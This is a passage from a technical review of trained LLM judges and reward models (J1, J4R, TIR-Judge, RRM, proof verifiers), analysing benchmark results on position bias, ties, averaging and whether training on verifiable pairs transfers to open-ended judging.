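Pointwise judges score each answer separately, so answer order doesn't affect them, but the order of other parts of the prompt still can. Their instructions often list the possible scores with a description of each, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour some scores because of their place in that list. When there are several grading criteria, their order can matter too. These biases affect both answers in a pair, so they may distort the scores without changing which answer scores higher.

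### Ties and averaging

A pointwise judge's verdict can't change with answer order, but the judge can give two answers the same score. J1 mostly gives scores between 8 and 10, so ties happen often. The ICLR 2026 version of the J1 paper compares the two formats on PPE Correctness and includes a multitask judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both formats at once. In the last column below, each tie gets half credit, the expected score if ties were broken at random.

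| J1 judge | Pairwise, average over orders | Pairwise, right in both | Flips | Pointwise, right | Ties | Pointwise, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, 32B, separate judges | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen, 32B, multitask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise format is better if a pairwise judge must be right in both orders, and that the pairwise format is better if each pair appears in one random order. The second conclusion depends on counting every tie between pointwise scores as an error, whereas a pairwise judge that can't decide must still pick an answer and will be right about half the time. If ties get half credit, the two formats are within about a point and a half of each other, and neither is consistently ahead.

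Multitask training improved accuracy by about two points in pairwise use and 1.3 in pointwise use. It reduced ties but increased pairwise flips from 14.5% to 17.0%, so reduced position bias doesn't explain the accuracy gain. The gain may come from practising two related tasks or from getting more training examples out of the same pairs.

Averaging several scores removes most ties. Two answers that both get 8 on one attempt are unlikely to have the same mean over 32 attempts. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, averaging 32 scores raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. A single randomly sampled score did no better than the judge's most likely one, so the improvement comes from averaging. Breaking every tie by coin flip would have gained about 6.9 points. The mean also appears to capture differences that a single score misses, which would explain the remaining three points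 or so.

The gains were large on mathematics (77.4% to 87.6%) and on instructions that a program can check (54.6% to 70.8%). The paper also reports a rise from 60.7% to 81.9% on code, but this is probably a misprint, since the overall average implies about 67%.

Taking a majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts helped the same Llama judge much less, raising it from 72.9% to 73.7%. Voting can only cancel errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the judge picks the second answer in most attempts, the majority verdict will be the second answer too. J4R gained more from voting. With about 30 votes in each order, its position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.9% to 64.9%, which suggests that many of its remaining errors were random. Position-consistent accuracy is also a harder measure because the verdicts in both orders have to be right, so it benefits from reducing random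 errors in each order.

### Ranking answers and supplying rewards

The pairwise format suits ranking a few answers of similar quality. The judge can look for the step where two solutions diverge, or notice that one letter answers a question the other leaves out. J1's scores for the chosen and rejected answers differ more when the judge sees both together. *MENLO* (2025), which trained judges to assess how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, also found that showing two answers together helped substantially, even though its judges then graded each on a five-point scale. Developers should still test each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge can't tell which answer is better.

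The number of pairwise comparisons rises quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each answer separately takes eight judgments. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with the first answer beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first.

Training a policy usually calls for the pointwise format, because GRPO needs a number for each answer in a group and a pointwise judge supplies it directly. Scores needn't be comparable across prompts, since GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. But if the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Averaging several scores per answer would fix this, but 32 scores for each of eight answers means 256 evaluations per prompt at every step, so a developer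 would probably have to use far fewer.

Pairwise judges can also supply rewards, for instance by comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer. A judge that favours the second position would overrate every new answer shown there, which makes position bias a problem for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which introduces the judge Rubric-ARM, randomises the answer order when collecting rewards. This turns a constant bias into noise that a policy can average out over many comparisons, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

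## Training on verifiable pairs alone and testing on open-ended ones

J4R is a good test of transfer because all its training pairs come from MATH and ReClor, which have answer keys. Any change in how well it judges chat or summaries is therefore transfer. Few experiments seem to restrict a judge's training pairs this way, and most of the others have a confound that the J4R experiment lacks.

### J4R on chat, long answers and summaries

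Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of J4R. One started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and the other from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They tested each model on three older test sets, before and after training. HHH (short for helpful, honest, harmless) covers helpfulness and safety. In LFQA, the judge compares long answers to open-ended questions, and in InstruSum, it compares summaries written to a user's instructions.

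| Starting model | Test set | Before | After | Change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B | HHH | 83.3 | 77.8 | −12 of 221 |
| CompassJudger-7B | LFQA | 70.0 | 67.7 | −6 of 260 |
| CompassJudger-7B | InstruSum | 64.2 | 66.9 | +11 of 411 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HHH | 72.4 | 76.5 | +9 of 221 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LFQA | 50.8 | 62.7 | +31 of 260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | InstruSum | 51.8 | 60.8 | +37 of 411 |

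The last column assumes the test-set sizes at which all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues expected this pattern. They think a strong judge loses some general ability when it is trained to specialise in reasoning, except on tasks that require reasoning, such as checking a summary against its source. A weak judge still has easy improvements to make, so the same training helps it on all tasks. ReClor may also have helped directly with InstruSum, since ReClor's questions test careful reading of short passages.

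Several of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Suppose training changed the outcome on 40 HHH pairs for CompassJudger, 26 for the worse and 14 for the better. If each change was equally likely to go either way, a gap that wide would appear about 8% of the time. The same calculation gives a probability of about 43% for the six-pair loss on LFQA. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Qwen's gains on LFQA and InstruSum. Even if training changed the outcome on 100 LFQA pairs and 150 InstruSum pairs, net gains of 31 and 37 would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. These calculations ignore differences between training runs, which can be several points for J4R.

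Qwen's improvement probably has little to do with learning to state its verdict in the required format, which J4R's reward encourages. In their main results, Xu, Zhou and colleagues flag two judges that had systematic trouble with the output format, and Qwen is not one of them.

Better consistency is a more serious alternative explanation. If the figures above are position-consistent accuracy, as in the paper's main results, the score rises one point for every two-point fall in the share of verdicts that flip when the answers swap places, even if average accuracy over the two orders stays the same. On ReasoningJudgeBench, training cut Qwen's flips from 42.2% to 26.4% of pairs. Its position-consistent accuracy rose by 11.4 points, but its average accuracy rose by only 3.5, from 51.3% to 54.8%. If flips fell by the same amount on the three open-ended sets, Qwen's average accuracy rose by about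 4 points on LFQA and 1 on InstruSum, and fell by about 4 on HHH. These estimates are pessimistic, because judges flip less on these easier sets, so their flip rates have less room to fall. But a good part of Qwen's gain could still come from learning to ignore answer order.

Training made CompassJudger more consistent on both JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, so changes in consistency can't explain its losses. If it also became more consistent on HHH, its average accuracy there fell by more than the 5.4 points in the table. So if the drop on HHH isn't due to chance, training on reasoning pairs made this judge worse at recognising the better answer.

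The instructions may be one cause of the loss. Under the J4R prompt, the judge has to choose the answer that reaches the correct response with the soundest reasoning, and disregard length and style. This suits mathematics, but many HHH pairs have no correct response in that sense. The instructions can't be the whole cause if CompassJudger received the same ones before training, as the paper's appendix indicates. However, CompassJudger may have followed them loosely at first, and reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards following them closely. Repeating the test with a prompt written for chat would show how much of the loss comes from the instructions.

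CompassJudger may also have lost some of its skill at judging chat. Its developers had trained it on a wide range of judging tasks, and J4R's tiny KL penalty does little to keep a judge close to its starting point. Training also shrank CompassJudger's lead over Qwen, from 10.9 points to 1.4 on HHH and from 19.2 to 5.0 on LFQA. Perhaps reasoning pairs teach both models a similar way of judging, which works better on chat than Qwen's original approach but worse than CompassJudger's.

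### How J4R's gains shrink on less familiar problems

If J4R learned a general skill, it should also improve on verifiable tasks unlike those it was trained on. ReasoningJudgeBench allows a rough check because its four sections differ in how closely they resemble MATH and ReClor. The figures are position-consistent accuracy.

| Section | Resemblance to the training pairs | CompassJudger-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after |
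|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Same subject, harder problems | 50.4 → 61.2 | 33.9 → 59.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Nearly half from ReClor | 35.0 → 43.8 | 29.6 → 42.0 |
| Specialist subjects | None from MATH or ReClor | 38.0 → 42.3 | 28.7 → 36.3 |
| Everyday reasoning | None from MATH or ReClor | 32.6 → 36.9 | 29.9 → 31.4 |

Both judges improved most on mathematics and least on the two unfamiliar sections. Qwen gained 25.8 points on mathematics and 1.5 on everyday reasoning, or five pairs out of 325.

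The judges' greater consistency may account for all of the improvement in the unfamiliar sections. Across the whole benchmark, CompassJudger's flips fell by about 12 points and Qwen's by about 16. Those drops would add roughly 6 and 8 points to position-consistent accuracy even if average accuracy didn't change. The gains on specialist subjects and everyday reasoning are all smaller than those amounts. If flips fell evenly across the sections, neither judge got better at picking the correct answer on these problems.

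JudgeBench doesn't show the same pattern. After training, the judge that started from CompassJudger gained 9.7 points on knowledge questions and 8.2 on reasoning puzzles, but got one fewer mathematics pair right. The paper also reports a rise from 38.1% to 56.9% on code, but 56.9% is also the overall average, and that average implies a code score of 50%. JudgeBench has few mathematics and code pairs, so it is weaker evidence about differences between subjects. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that the decline on ReasoningJudgeBench is general.

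### TIR-Judge with one kind of training data

Xu, Chen and colleagues trained versions of TIR-Judge-Zero on chat data alone, on reasoning data alone, and on a mixture of the two. Neither of the first two versions transferred well to the other kind of task, and the version trained on the mixture generalised better.

This seems to be evidence against transfer in both directions, but Xu, Chen and colleagues mainly attribute it to a shortage of prompts that call for running code, which they say kept the judge from learning to use its tools properly. Their explanation is convincing for the chat-only judge, because TIR-Judge's reward discourages running code on chat prompts. That judge therefore has to assess mathematics and programming without practice in the tool it was designed to use.

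The explanation works less well for the reasoning-only judge, because reasoning prompts are where code is allowed and useful. That judge may have run code on chat prompts where it didn't help. It may also have struggled with unfamiliar instructions, since the paper has separate templates for judging with and without tools. Or it may have learned nothing that helps with judging chat, which is the possibility that matters for transfer.

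The amount of data could also have affected the result. Only 5,000 examples, about a fifth of the full training set, concern helpfulness or safety. Unless the two training sets were the same size, the chat-only judge trained on far less data than the one trained on the mixture.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of tools from the effect of data. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained a text-only judge on the full mixture, with the same settings but no code execution. The judge with tools was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on the chat and safety sections of RM-Bench. So part of what TIR-Judge learns on verifiable tasks is how to use code, which doesn't help it compare two pieces of advice. Repeating the data experiment without code execution would show whether reasoning pairs transfer poorly when the judge has no tools.

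Even training on the full mixture improved judging of chat much less than judging of mathematics. On RM-Bench, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 82.9% to 91.9% on mathematics and from 88.6% to 93.9% on safety, but only from 78.6% to 80.1% on chat. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, the model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.4%. The training set included some open-ended pairs, so these small changes on chat reflect the combined effect of those pairs and the reasoning pairs.

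Xu, Chen and colleagues see better evidence of generalisation in IFBench. It contains many constraints that a program cannot check, whereas most of TIR-Judge's instruction-following data has checkable ones. TIR-Judge-Zero still improved on IFBench, from 61.3% to 68.9% with 8 billion parameters and from 62.2% to 70.3% with 4 billion.

These gains could have come entirely from checkable constraints, though. On the IFEval part of PPE Correctness, where a program can check every constraint, the same two judges gained 22.4 and 23.8 points. If about a third of IFBench's pairs depend on checkable constraints, an equal improvement on those pairs would account for the whole IFBench gain. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of constraint would show whether the judges also improved on uncheckable ones. The training set also included human preferences about helpfulness, which may have helped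 with the uncheckable constraints.

### Other judges trained on mixtures

Some papers use training mixtures that don't isolate the effect of verifiable pairs, so they aren't a clean test of transfer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces judges called RRMs, trained with GRPO from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. For the 32-billion-parameter RRM, one training pair in eight came from questions with an answer key. The 7-billion-parameter RRM was trained without such pairs, using existing preference data and pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

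The larger judge agreed with 78.8% of PandaLM's human labels and the smaller one with 72.9%. This gap can't be attributed to the answer-key pairs, because the larger model would probably have done better on any training data. The smaller judge, trained without those pairs, also scored 88.0% on the MATH part of PPE Correctness. Much of this ability may come from its starting model, whose earlier training included a lot of mathematical reasoning.

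The same paper's comparison of the RRMs with DirectJudge is more useful. DirectJudge has the same starting models and training data as the RRMs but gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first.

| Test | DirectJudge, 7B | RRM, 7B | DirectJudge, 32B | RRM, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| RewardBench Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
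| PandaLM, agreement with people | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Written reasoning added 7 to 10 points on mathematics and code, about 2 on PandaLM, and little or nothing on chat. If verifiable pairs mainly improve the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, these figures suggest that the improvement has limited value for chat, at least for models of this kind. The RewardBench chat sections are an imperfect test because they contain easy pairs and trick questions. PandaLM's labels cover clarity and formality as well as adherence to instructions, and reasoning helped a little there at both model sizes.

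Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) come closer to the right experiment in *CompassJudger-2*. Their training set includes judgments of answers to knowledge and mathematics questions, which they checked against answer keys, and judgments of chat responses according to a stated style. Removing either of these would have tested transfer, but they removed two other parts instead. Without the judgments generated for public preference data, the judge became less consistent and did notably worse on RMB, the test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing general instruction data, which contains no judging tasks, hardly affected its judging but weakened its other abilities. The "verifiable rewards" in the paper's subtitle refer to checking the judge's verdict against a label, including on chat.

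*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) takes the mixed approach further by training its FARE judges on many tasks and domains at once. The judges learn by imitating outputs that pass a filter, without reinforcement learning. The paper recommends them as starting points for further training in a particular domain. J4R's losses on HHH suggest that anyone who does this should retest the judge on tasks it could already do.

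### A judge of proofs tested on final answers

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge can score better on new data without judging more accurately. The study used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The judge saw one proof at a time and accepted or rejected it.

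They then tested the judge on two other kinds of data. The first was 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The second was solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each problem, half the solutions had the right final answer. They tried a lenient prompt, called OPC, and a stricter one, called GIMO, and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts.

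| Prompt | Training | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Proofs: F1 | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC | None | 22.9 | 100.0 | 37.2 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| OPC | GRPO | 54.0 | 94.6 | 68.8 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| GIMO | None | 57.6 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| GIMO | GRPO | 49.7 | 95.8 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

With the lenient prompt, training nearly doubled the F1 score on proofs. But the untrained model did just as well with the stricter prompt, and training lowered its score under that prompt. GRPO seems mainly to have made a lenient judge stricter.

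The final answers support this reading. A judge that accepted every solution would have 50% precision. Training with the lenient prompt raised precision by only about two points, within the normal variation between runs, while recall fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The low recall may be partly justified, because a solution can reach the right number through a faulty argument. But a judge that accepted only sound arguments would rarely accept a wrong answer, and over a third of the solutions this judge accepted had one. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly calibrated the judge, probably by teaching it to detect stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

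Their training data may have encouraged this. On test proofs from the same collection, a small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75.3% accuracy, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4. A crude rule that rejected any problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted the rest only if the text contained a row of three dashes reached 65.1%. Models that wrote better proofs tended to use those dashes as a divider.

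Giving the untrained judge a grading rubric for each problem raised its precision on final answers from 60.4% to 92.3%, far more than training did. With a rubric, a judge has less to work out about what a correct solution requires. An essay prompt doesn't automatically provide such a rubric, so a judge of essays also has to decide what the rubric should contain.

Unlike J4R's, this study moves from human-marked proofs to answer keys, stays within mathematics, and has the judge assess one solution at a time. A pairwise judge has no threshold for acceptance, so it can't improve by becoming stricter.

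### Training on human votes alone

JudgePanel tests transfer in the opposite direction. Qian and colleagues trained it on about 8,500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, labeled by people's votes. Before the optional adaptation to particular domains, it scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, whose labels come from answer keys. The best of the 12 other models in their main comparison, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, scored 67.1%. JudgePanel's lead over that model was smaller on PPE Preference, 45.6% to 42.9%, even though that benchmark consists of the same kind of votes as the training data.

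JudgePanel doesn't establish that votes teach a judge to recognise correct answers, because it started from Qwen3-14B, a capable reasoning model that the main comparison leaves out, and first learned to imitate discussions among several stronger models. Those discussions often concern correctness. The paper's example is a puzzle about how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both answers wrongly multiply the time to get 16 hours, and the panel calls a tie because the shirts dry simultaneously.

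There is some evidence of transfer from open-ended to verifiable tasks in models trained to write answers rather than judge them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts improves these models' mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does. To test for this transfer in judges, a researcher could train one copy of a model on pairs labeled by an answer key and another on the same number of pairs labeled by human votes, without a teacher or tools, and test both copies on both kinds of task.

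## What mixed training gains on correctness and on human preference

J1's training set mixes about 5,000 mathematics pairs with 17,000 pairs from WildChat, so its results show the combined effect of both kinds. The trained judges are much better than the models they started from on most tests. The exception is PPE Preference, which consists of people's votes, where the smallest judge improved by about four points and the larger ones hardly improved at all.

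### J1's results by what each test measures

Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges of three sizes. The table gives each starting model's accuracy before and after training. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval figures are position-consistent accuracy, and the others come from showing the judge each pair in one random order. The 32-billion-parameter judge is the multitask version from the ICLR 2026 paper.

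| Test | Mainly measures | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Correctness | 54.7 → 59.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 66.5 → 76.8 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | 32.3 → 42.0 | 48.6 → 60.0 | 70.8 → 71.4 |
| RM-Bench | Substance despite style | 54.0 → 73.4 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 88.1 → 90.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | Instruction-following | 30.2 → 48.3 | 52.2 → 69.3 | 70.0 → 77.1 |
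| RewardBench | A mixture | 69.5 → 85.7 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 90.9 → 93.6 |
| PPE Preference | Taste | 56.4 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 66.5 → 66.8 |

For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the paper reports only the average of PPE's two halves, so the last two figures for Qwen3 are approximations calculated from that average and the correctness scores. The paper also lists the gain in the PPE average as 5.1 points, although its own scores differ by 5.3, so the true change on human votes could be slightly negative. In either case the change is close to zero, while correctness rose by more than 10 points.

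The 70-billion-parameter judge also gained much more on correctness (7.2 points) than on human votes (0.4 points). Whitehouse and colleagues tested on about 10,200 votes, so 0.4 points is roughly 40 pairs. If the trained and untrained judges gave different verdicts on a fifth of the pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of that size. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained 3.9 points on votes, or about 400 pairs, which is far too many to attribute to chance. Its gain on correctness was only slightly larger, at 4.5 points.

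The gains on PPE Correctness also vary by subject.

| Part of PPE Correctness | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | +7.1 | +12.9 | +9.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +9.3 | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.8 | +4.7 | +15.0 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | +3.0 | +6.4 | +10.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | +1.2 | +5.0 | +7.5 |

The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 5 to 7 points on the four parts other than MATH, which also supplied J1's mathematics pairs, so its gains were not limited to grading competition problems.

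The 15-point gain on GPQA looks like the table's best evidence of transfer, but it may be partly due to a low starting score. Untrained Qwen3-32B scored 53.6% on GPQA, below the 61.2% of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. Yet on JudgeBench, whose questions are also hard, Qwen3 was right in both orders on 70.8% of pairs, against 48.6% for Llama. One possible cause of the low GPQA score is output length. Whitehouse and colleagues limited outputs to 4,096 tokens at test time, and a reasoning model can easily exceed that on a difficult science question and never reach a verdict. If this happened to untrained Qwen3, part of J1's gain came from learning to finish in time. Training also added only 0.6 points on JudgeBench, or two pairs out of 350, which is another reason for caution about reading the GPQA gain as transfer.

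The 8-billion-parameter judge's 18.1-point gain on FollowBenchEval is also hard to reconcile with its 1.2-point gain on IFEval, because both test whether an answer obeys stated constraints. FollowBenchEval requires the right verdict whichever answer comes first and IFEval doesn't, so greater consistency probably accounts for a good part of the larger gain.

### Which half of the data helped

When a judge is trained on a mixture, its results don't show which part of the mixture produced which gain. The mathematics pairs are the obvious source of the correctness gains, but the WildChat prompts lean towards logic and science, so they may also have contributed. The small judge's gain on human votes could have come from WildChat, mathematics, or practice at writing careful comparisons of any kind.

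The ICLR 2026 paper doesn't separate the effects of the mathematics pairs and the WildChat pairs, because every version of J1 is trained on both. Whitehouse and colleagues vary the reward, the instructions, the output format, the order of the answers and the sampling temperature. Two more runs, one on the mathematics pairs alone and one on an equal number of WildChat pairs, would separate the effects. J4R is closer to that experiment because it is trained only on pairs with an answer key, but it also differs from J1 in its starting models, instructions and training algorithm.

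The paper's comparison models help separate the effect of the pairs from that of learning to reason. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama to imitate its reasoning model R1, without any of J1's pairs. The table shows how many points this general reasoning training adds to ordinary Llama at 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Reasoning training from DeepSeek | J1 |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | +11.3 | +13.2 |
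| PPE, both halves | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| RewardBench | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | +2.4 | +17.1 |
| JudgeBench | −2.6 | +11.4 |

On RM-Bench and PPE, a model trained to reason at length gets most of J1's gain without training on any preference pairs. The same is true of the 8-billion-parameter models, where DeepSeek's training adds 15.3 points on RM-Bench and J1's adds 19.4. Training on pairs makes a much bigger difference on the other three tests. FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench both require consistent verdicts, which J1's training encouraged by presenting each pair in both orders. RewardBench doesn't require them, so J1's extra 6.4 points there need another explanation.

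### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A judge can't match every vote if the voters disagree. Each label in PPE Preference is one person's vote on one pair, so the votes don't directly show how often two people would agree. Many of the pairs appear to be close. Frick and colleagues chose answers from 20 popular models that had already been through preference training, expecting the answers to be hard to tell apart. They also leave out ties when calculating accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues' 10,200 pairs are presumably what remains of the full 16,038 after ties are removed, which would mean that more than a third of the votes were ties.

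The agreement rate between two people limits a judge's accuracy, but it doesn't fix the limit exactly. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A in some pair. The best possible judge always picks the majority's choice, so it matches a randomly chosen voter with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Let $m = |2p-1|$ be the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Averaged over all pairs, the agreement rate $a$ and the best possible accuracy $c$ are

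$$a = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[m]}{2}.$$

Because $m$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of $m^2$ and at most the square root of that average. Therefore

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

Zeng and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 66% for AlpacaFarm's human comparisons, which puts the ceiling between 66% and 78%. It would be 66% if people were unanimous on 32% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 78% if they split 78 to 22 on every pair. The 63% they cite for MT-Bench would give a range of 63% to 75%, but that figure may count a tie as a third answer, which lowers agreement, so it is less useful for estimating the ceiling on a test that drops ties.

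Based on other judges' scores, the ceiling is probably no lower than about 68 or 69%. The best score in Frick and colleagues' results is 68.6%, from a panel that combines several models' verdicts. Among single models, GPT-4o scored 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. The 70-billion-parameter J1 started at 65.9% and gained 0.4 points. It had room to gain 2.7 points if the ceiling is 68.6%, and about 12 if the ceiling is 78%.

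Human disagreement therefore explains why a large gain was unlikely, but not why there was almost no gain. It also helps explain why the smallest judge improved most. That judge started at 56.4%, about 12 points below the best panel, and training closed about a third of that gap.

The scores may also be flat because voters and J1 judge answers by different criteria. J1 is instructed to choose the answer that better follows the user's request and not to let length influence the choice. Visitors to Chatbot Arena get no such instruction, and may well vote for a longer or better-formatted answer. Frick and colleagues found some evidence that style affects the votes. When they adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for style, accuracy on PPE Preference predicted the rankings slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. A judge that learned to ignore style more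 thoroughly could therefore mispredict some votes it used to get right, while getting others right because it spots more mistakes.

Spotting mistakes also matters less often in conversation. Every pair in PPE Correctness contains one right and one wrong answer, but when two strong chatbots answer an everyday question, often both are right or the question has no right answer. Even among the mathematical prompts in PPE Preference, many pairs presumably contain two correct solutions, so the vote depends on which explanation the visitor preferred.

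J1's pointwise version shows the same limit. With 32 scores averaged for each answer, the 70-billion-parameter judge beat the pairwise judge's single verdict by about two points on PPE Correctness. But on PPE Preference it reached 65.1%, about a point below the pairwise judge, and with only one score per answer it matched just 50.6% of the votes. Ties count as errors there, so the low figure suggests that the judge often gave both answers the same score, not necessarily that it was guessing.

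### Why Chat-Hard rose so much

RewardBench seems to give a more encouraging picture of open-ended judging. The table breaks J1's results down by section.

| RewardBench section | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7 → 92.9 | 96.9 → 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 46.1 → 80.3 | 77.4 → 90.1 |
| Safety | 64.4 → 85.6 | 77.6 → 91.9 |
| Reasoning | 74.7 → 83.9 | 89.6 → 94.9 |

After training, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored about the same as the 70-billion one, with 89.5% on Chat-Hard and 90.5% on Safety. All these scores are probably slightly too high, because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench accuracy to choose which version of each model to report, but that can't account for gains of 13 or 34 points.

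Chat-Hard's prompts are open-ended in form, but Lambert and colleagues took most of its pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is objectively better at following the instruction. The next table shows what Chat-Hard contains and how accurately GPT-4 judged each LLMBar part in Zeng and colleagues' tests, first when asked only for the better answer and then with a few general rules added. One rule told GPT-4 to prioritize whether the answer "honestly executes the instruction".

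| Part of Chat-Hard | Pairs | Where the worse answer comes from | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | A similar instruction in the same dataset | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | An instruction altered by GPT-4 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | A request to GPT-4 for an unhelpful answer | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Trick pairs written by people | 75.0 | 80.4 |
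| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Existing comparison data, checked by hand | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| MT-Bench | 37 | Answers scored 5 or 6, against 7 or 8 | – | – |

GPTInst is almost the same recipe as J1's WildChat pairs. For Neighbor, Zeng and colleagues searched for a similar instruction instead of having a model write one. Given an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, they chose

$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I''),$$

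the most similar instruction whose similarity is still below a threshold $\epsilon$. They usually had a weak model answer the original and took the other answer from a stronger source, so that the off-topic answer would look better. J1's pairs lack that last feature, since Mixtral wrote both answers, but in Neighbor too the judge has to notice that one answer responds to a different request.

Neighbor and GPTInst supply 226 of Chat-Hard's 456 pairs, or 49.6%. After training, the 70-billion-parameter judge got about 58 more pairs right and the 8-billion-parameter judge about 156 more. Both gains are smaller than 226 pairs, so either could in principle have come entirely from these two parts. Separate scores for each part would show how much of each gain came from them.

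Zeng and colleagues selected the LLMBar pairs in a way that makes large gains easier. They had four ChatGPT-based judges evaluate each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. Every pair outside the Natural part is therefore one that a typical judge of 2023 tended to misjudge, and a weak judge with ChatGPT's biases will score below 50%, as untrained Llama-8B did on Chat-Hard. Changing those biases can then raise its score greatly. The rules in GPT-4's prompt had this kind of effect without any training, raising its accuracy by 14.5 points on Neighbor and 9.8 on GPTInst, but by only 1.1 on GPTOut, where the worse answer is a bad attempt at the right instruction. Some of J1's gain may likewise reflect a change in which criteria it prioritizes more than a better ability to judge quality.

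EvalPlanner, trained on the same pairs with DPO, gives the clearest evidence that a judge can improve on Chat-Hard without getting better at finding correct answers or predicting people's choices. The 8-billion-parameter version raised Llama's Chat-Hard score from 46.1% to 84.0%, a larger gain than J1's. But accuracy on PPE Correctness fell from 54.7% to 52.8%, and agreement with voters, calculated from its PPE average, fell from 56.4% to just under 56%.

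J1 may have learned something fairly simple. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number without writing any reasoning, on the same pairs and from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. It scored 82.6% on RewardBench, against 85.7% for J1 and 69.5% for Llama without this training. Most of the improvement on RewardBench therefore didn't require written reasoning, but on PPE the reward model gained about half as much as J1.

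The gain on Safety needs a different explanation, since neither half of J1's training data was built to teach when a refusal is right. General ability doesn't seem to be the main factor. OpenAI's o3 scores 79.8% on Safety, below the smallest J1's 85.6%, although o3 gets 75.7% of JudgeBench right in both orders and the smallest J1 only 42.0%. A judge can lose points on Safety when its judgments about which requests deserve a refusal differ from RewardBench's labels, and training may have changed J1's judgments on this. EvalPlanner's Safety score rose almost as much, from 64.4% to 83.4%, so the training pairs are probably the cause, but why they help is unclear. The gain counts as transfer in the sense that the pairs were not designed to teach this kind of judging, but it has little to do with recognising good advice or good prose.

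Scores on the plain Chat section hardly changed. The 70-billion-parameter judge lost 0.8 points, or about three pairs. Both judges scored above 92% before training, so neither had much room to improve.

### Strong general models on research proposals

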